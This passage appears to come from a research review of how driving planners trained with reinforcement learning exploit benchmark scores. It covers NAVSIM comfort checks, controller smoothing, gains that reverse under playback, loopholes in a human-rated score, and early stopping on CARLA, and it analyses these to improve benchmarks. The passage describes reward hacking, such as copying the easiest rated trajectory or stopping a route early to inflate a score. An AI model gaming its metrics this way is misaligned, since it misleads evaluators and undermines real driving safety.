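A pass-or-fail limit can also hide a gradual decline. Plan-R1 learned to plan by imitation and then trained on a reward similar to nuPlan's score. In reactive traffic, its nuPlan score rose from 0.810 to 0.877, but its average peak forward jerk also rose, from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³. Its comfort score fell only from 0.996 to 0.987. The decline is mild. Average peak jerk stayed well below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13 m/s³, and Plan-R1's headings became smoother.

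An obvious repair is to grade comfort on a continuous scale. Zhu and colleagues rescored DiffusionDrive's plans with three of these scales. The second version stayed ahead of the first on all three, and it kept 65% of its lead on Navhard under the strictest one. Nobody retrained a planner on these scales, so the experiment shows only how they grade existing plans. Like the original check, the scales also have the weakness of measuring the motion after a controller has smoothed it.

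### A controller that smooths the plan

NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car as a controller steers it along the plan, not the plan itself. The controller cannot follow every kink in the plan, so many disappear before scoring. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but in the scored motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

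Zhu and colleagues tested how much the kinks affect the score by smoothing DiffusionDrive's plans. They replaced each point, except the first and last, with the average of that point and its two neighbours. This removed 70% of the heading jitter on Navhard and 74% on another set of hard scenes. PDMS changed by −0.003 and +0.007, neither distinguishable from zero. Qwen-Drive's plans had smooth paths but uneven speeds. Evening out the speeds nearly halved the largest planned speed change, from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and lowered PDMS by only 0.0002.

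If the score barely responds to kinks, it does not reward them, so they must have another source. One possibility is the random noise that some planners add to a trajectory to create alternatives. *HAD* (Yao, Sun et al., 2026) notes that such noise often produces zigzags. This explanation would fit Qwen-Drive, which varied its plans only in slow, smooth ways during training and whose heading jitter rose very little. It would also fit NoRD, which picks from a fixed list of trajectories derived from human driving. ZTRS uses a similar list, but the comparison does not include it.

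### Gains that reverse in closed loop

A jagged plan may be harmless if the controller always smooths it. To see how much the gains depended on the controller, Zhu and colleagues tested the planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves. They used 288 scenes from a set that was difficult for an earlier planner. Each planner replanned every half second for four seconds, while the other road users followed their recorded paths.

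Each planner drove under two conditions. In one, the controller tracked the plan as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly to the plan's position for half a second ahead, at the speed implied by the plan. The table gives PDMS before and after optimisation. For TOAD, "after" means with search.

| Planner | Controller | Change | Playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
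| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

Reinforcement learning improved the ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive when the controller tracked their plans, but made them worse when the car followed the plans exactly. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller, but rose from 26 to 111 when the car followed its plans exactly. NoRD and TOAD improved under both conditions, so optimising a score does not always make a planner depend on one controller.

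Qwen-Drive's failures under playback followed a pattern in which the car kept speeding up even though its plans included slowing down. Suppose a plan has the car reaching 8 m/s in half a second and slowing to 7 m/s half a second later. When the car reaches 8 m/s, the planner makes a new plan that has it going 9 m/s at the moment the old plan had it at 7, and slowing only after that. In an earlier playback run, 82.6% of the trained planner's plans included a slowdown. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan had the car going faster than the previous plan did for the same moment. Before reinforcement learning, this happened in one scene. In one case the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road at a junction.

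Replanning seems to be necessary for the reversal. When Zhu and colleagues had the car carry out Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback lowered the trained planner's score by only 0.005. The controller may suppress variations that build up under playback, but they did not isolate any and do not claim to know which feature of the plans causes the reversal. NoRD's fixed list and TOAD's penalties might explain why those two kept their gains, but that would need separate tests.

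Playback is not a realistic test by itself, since no real car follows a plan exactly. A controller that can follow rough plans is useful, and Zhu and colleagues do not count this tolerance as a fault in the benchmark. The reversal is still a warning for anyone who moves a planner trained with one controller to a car with another. How the planner would drive in that car is unknown, because the experiment covered only two extremes, in short scenes picked for their difficulty. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring the plan as well as the resulting motion, and repeating the test with a different way of following the plan. They have not tried either as a training objective.

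### Wider scores and separate rewards

A score that covers more aspects of driving reveals more of the damage. When Zhu and colleagues graded the same Navtest plans by EPDMS, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019 and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to 0.003. On the two-stage Navhard test, which also checks whether successive plans agree, ReCogDrive-2B's score went from 0.278 to 0.270, a change too small to distinguish from zero. It left the road less often, but its first-stage score for consistency between plans fell from 0.764 to 0.329. NoRD still improved clearly, from 0.178 to 0.257. These planners did not train on EPDMS, so the results cannot show whether doing so would have made them drive better or only shifted the damage to behavior that EPDMS does not measure.

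Yao and colleagues change how training uses the score instead. They argue that a single combined reward is too coarse and can lead to reward hacking, so their planner, HAD, has a separate output for each rule. For a group of 25 similar trajectories, training raises

$$\sum_m \alpha_m \sum_j p_j^{(m)}\,\bar{r}_j^{(m)}$$

where $\bar{r}_j^{(m)}$ is trajectory $j$'s score on rule $m$, standardised within the group, $p_j^{(m)}$ is the probability that the output for rule $m$ gives to that trajectory, and $\alpha_m$ is the rule's weight. As in the method by Girgis and colleagues, standardising each term separately keeps one from drowning out the others. The table compares rewards for the same planner on Navtest, with all figures out of 100.

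| Reward | Stays on the road | Progress | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the human trajectory | 91.2 | 88.7 | 3.9 | 62.6 |
| PDMS as one number | 96.7 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| A separate reward for each rule | 97.3 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 88.6 |

Separate rewards raised the score by 0.8 points, mostly through staying on the road and more consistent plans, but slightly reduced progress. This modest gain on a rule-based score does not show that the planner exploits the rules less. Yao and colleagues did not measure how jagged the plans were. They ran HAD in closed loop on HUGSIM but did not compare it with a version trained on the combined reward. HAD also learns from human trajectories throughout, so it is not label-free.

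During training, HAD matches each trajectory it produces to the nearest one in a list of 8,192 and uses that trajectory's scores instead of running a simulation. This cut training time from 64.4 hours to 13.6. However, the scores may now miss some flaws, because a slightly jagged plan can receive the score of a smooth neighbour.

### Loopholes in a score based on human ratings

Human judgement can replace rules where the rules work badly. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flock of birds on the road, for which a time-to-collision is hard to calculate. It also notes that PDMS heavily penalises a car for partly leaving the road, which may be justified in an emergency. The dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations. For part of it, experts rated three possible five-second trajectories per scene from 0 to 10. A planner's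 rater feedback score depends on how closely its trajectory matches a highly rated one. Training on this score needs labels, because people supply the ratings, but a planner can exploit the score in much the same way as a rule-based one.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two loopholes in the score. The score compares positions only at three and five seconds, so a plan can deviate between those times without penalty. It also counts only the rated trajectory that gives the plan its best result, so a planner can learn to copy only the easiest of the highly rated trajectories.

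They closed both in the training reward. The new reward compares positions at every full second from one to five, and replaces the best match with a weighted sum over the rated trajectories:

$$\tilde{R}_a = \sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\; y_p\, d_{p,a}$$

Here $y_p$ is the rating of trajectory $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ measures how close the plan is to that trajectory at time $a$. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the sum favours high ratings. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner cannot alter them by changing its plan.

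Suppose the ratings are 9, 7 and 4, and $\tau$ is 0.3. The weights are then 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. A plan that matches the trajectory rated 9 and is far from the others scores 5.1, while one that matches the trajectory rated 7 scores 2.2. The original rule would score them 9 and 7, so the new reward favors the better plan much more strongly.

Lu and colleagues trained on 338 recordings and tested on 100 others, always grading with the original score. The planner started at 7.70.

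| Training reward | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Original score | 7.990 |
| Five points in time | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum, $\tau = 1$ | 8.147 |
| Both changes, $\tau = 1$ | 8.130 |
| Both changes, $\tau = 0.3$ | 8.211 |

The improvement came from the weighted sum. Adding more points in time slightly lowered the test score in both direct comparisons, but this is weak evidence about whether the change worked. The test still didn't measure anything between the two original points, so a plan that no longer wandered there would not have scored higher. The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues used the same 100 recordings to choose when to stop training.

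They describe the loopholes as risks but do not measure how much a planner exploited either one. In one variant of their method, the score on the training recordings kept rising while the test score fell, which they call a sign of reward hacking. With only 338 recordings, ordinary overfitting could produce the same pattern.

### Stopping early in CARLA

People can also exploit a benchmark directly, without training. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the penalty factor in the driving score by a number below 1. The validation routes average 12.4 kilometres and contain roughly 100 staged situations each, so the penalties accumulate.

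Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this means for a planner that makes mistakes at a steady rate. If its infractions multiply the score by $I$ per kilometre, its expected score after a fraction $x$ of a route of $L$ kilometres is roughly

$$\text{DS}(x) = 100\,x\,I^{\,xL}$$

The completed distance grows steadily while the penalty factor shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop, $xL = -1/\ln I$ kilometres from the start. For the imitation-trained planner, $I$ was about 0.43, so the best stopping distance was 1.18 kilometres.

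Since this was only an estimate, Zimmerlin and colleagues made the car stop after 1.5 kilometres. Its driving score on the validation routes rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while the share of the route it completed fell from 69% to 11%. None of the leading entries on the official test completed more than 18.1% of their routes, and Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of these entries stopped early in some way, on purpose or not.

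A planner trained on this score would have the same incentive. CaRL's reward largely avoids this incentive because a later infraction cannot reduce the points already earned.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying route completion by $I$ itself, which makes the expected score rise in proportion to distance. When they regraded their planner this way, with smaller penalties, stopping early lowered its score. CARLA's organisers acknowledged in 2025 that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop, and changed the penalty that March. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new factor as

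$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. The old factor for hitting a vehicle was 0.6. For a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route, the two formulas give these scores:

| Distance driven | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
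| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the new formula, this car scores higher if it continues. Stopping early can still help planners that rarely make mistakes, although the organisers say it will no longer work. Suppose another car has completed 95% of a route without an infraction, and a difficult junction lies ahead. It scores 95 if it stops, 100 if it finishes cleanly and 58.8 if it finishes but hits a vehicle on the way. Ignoring other penalties, stopping has the higher expected score when the chance of a collision is above 12.1%, compared with 12.5% under the old formula.
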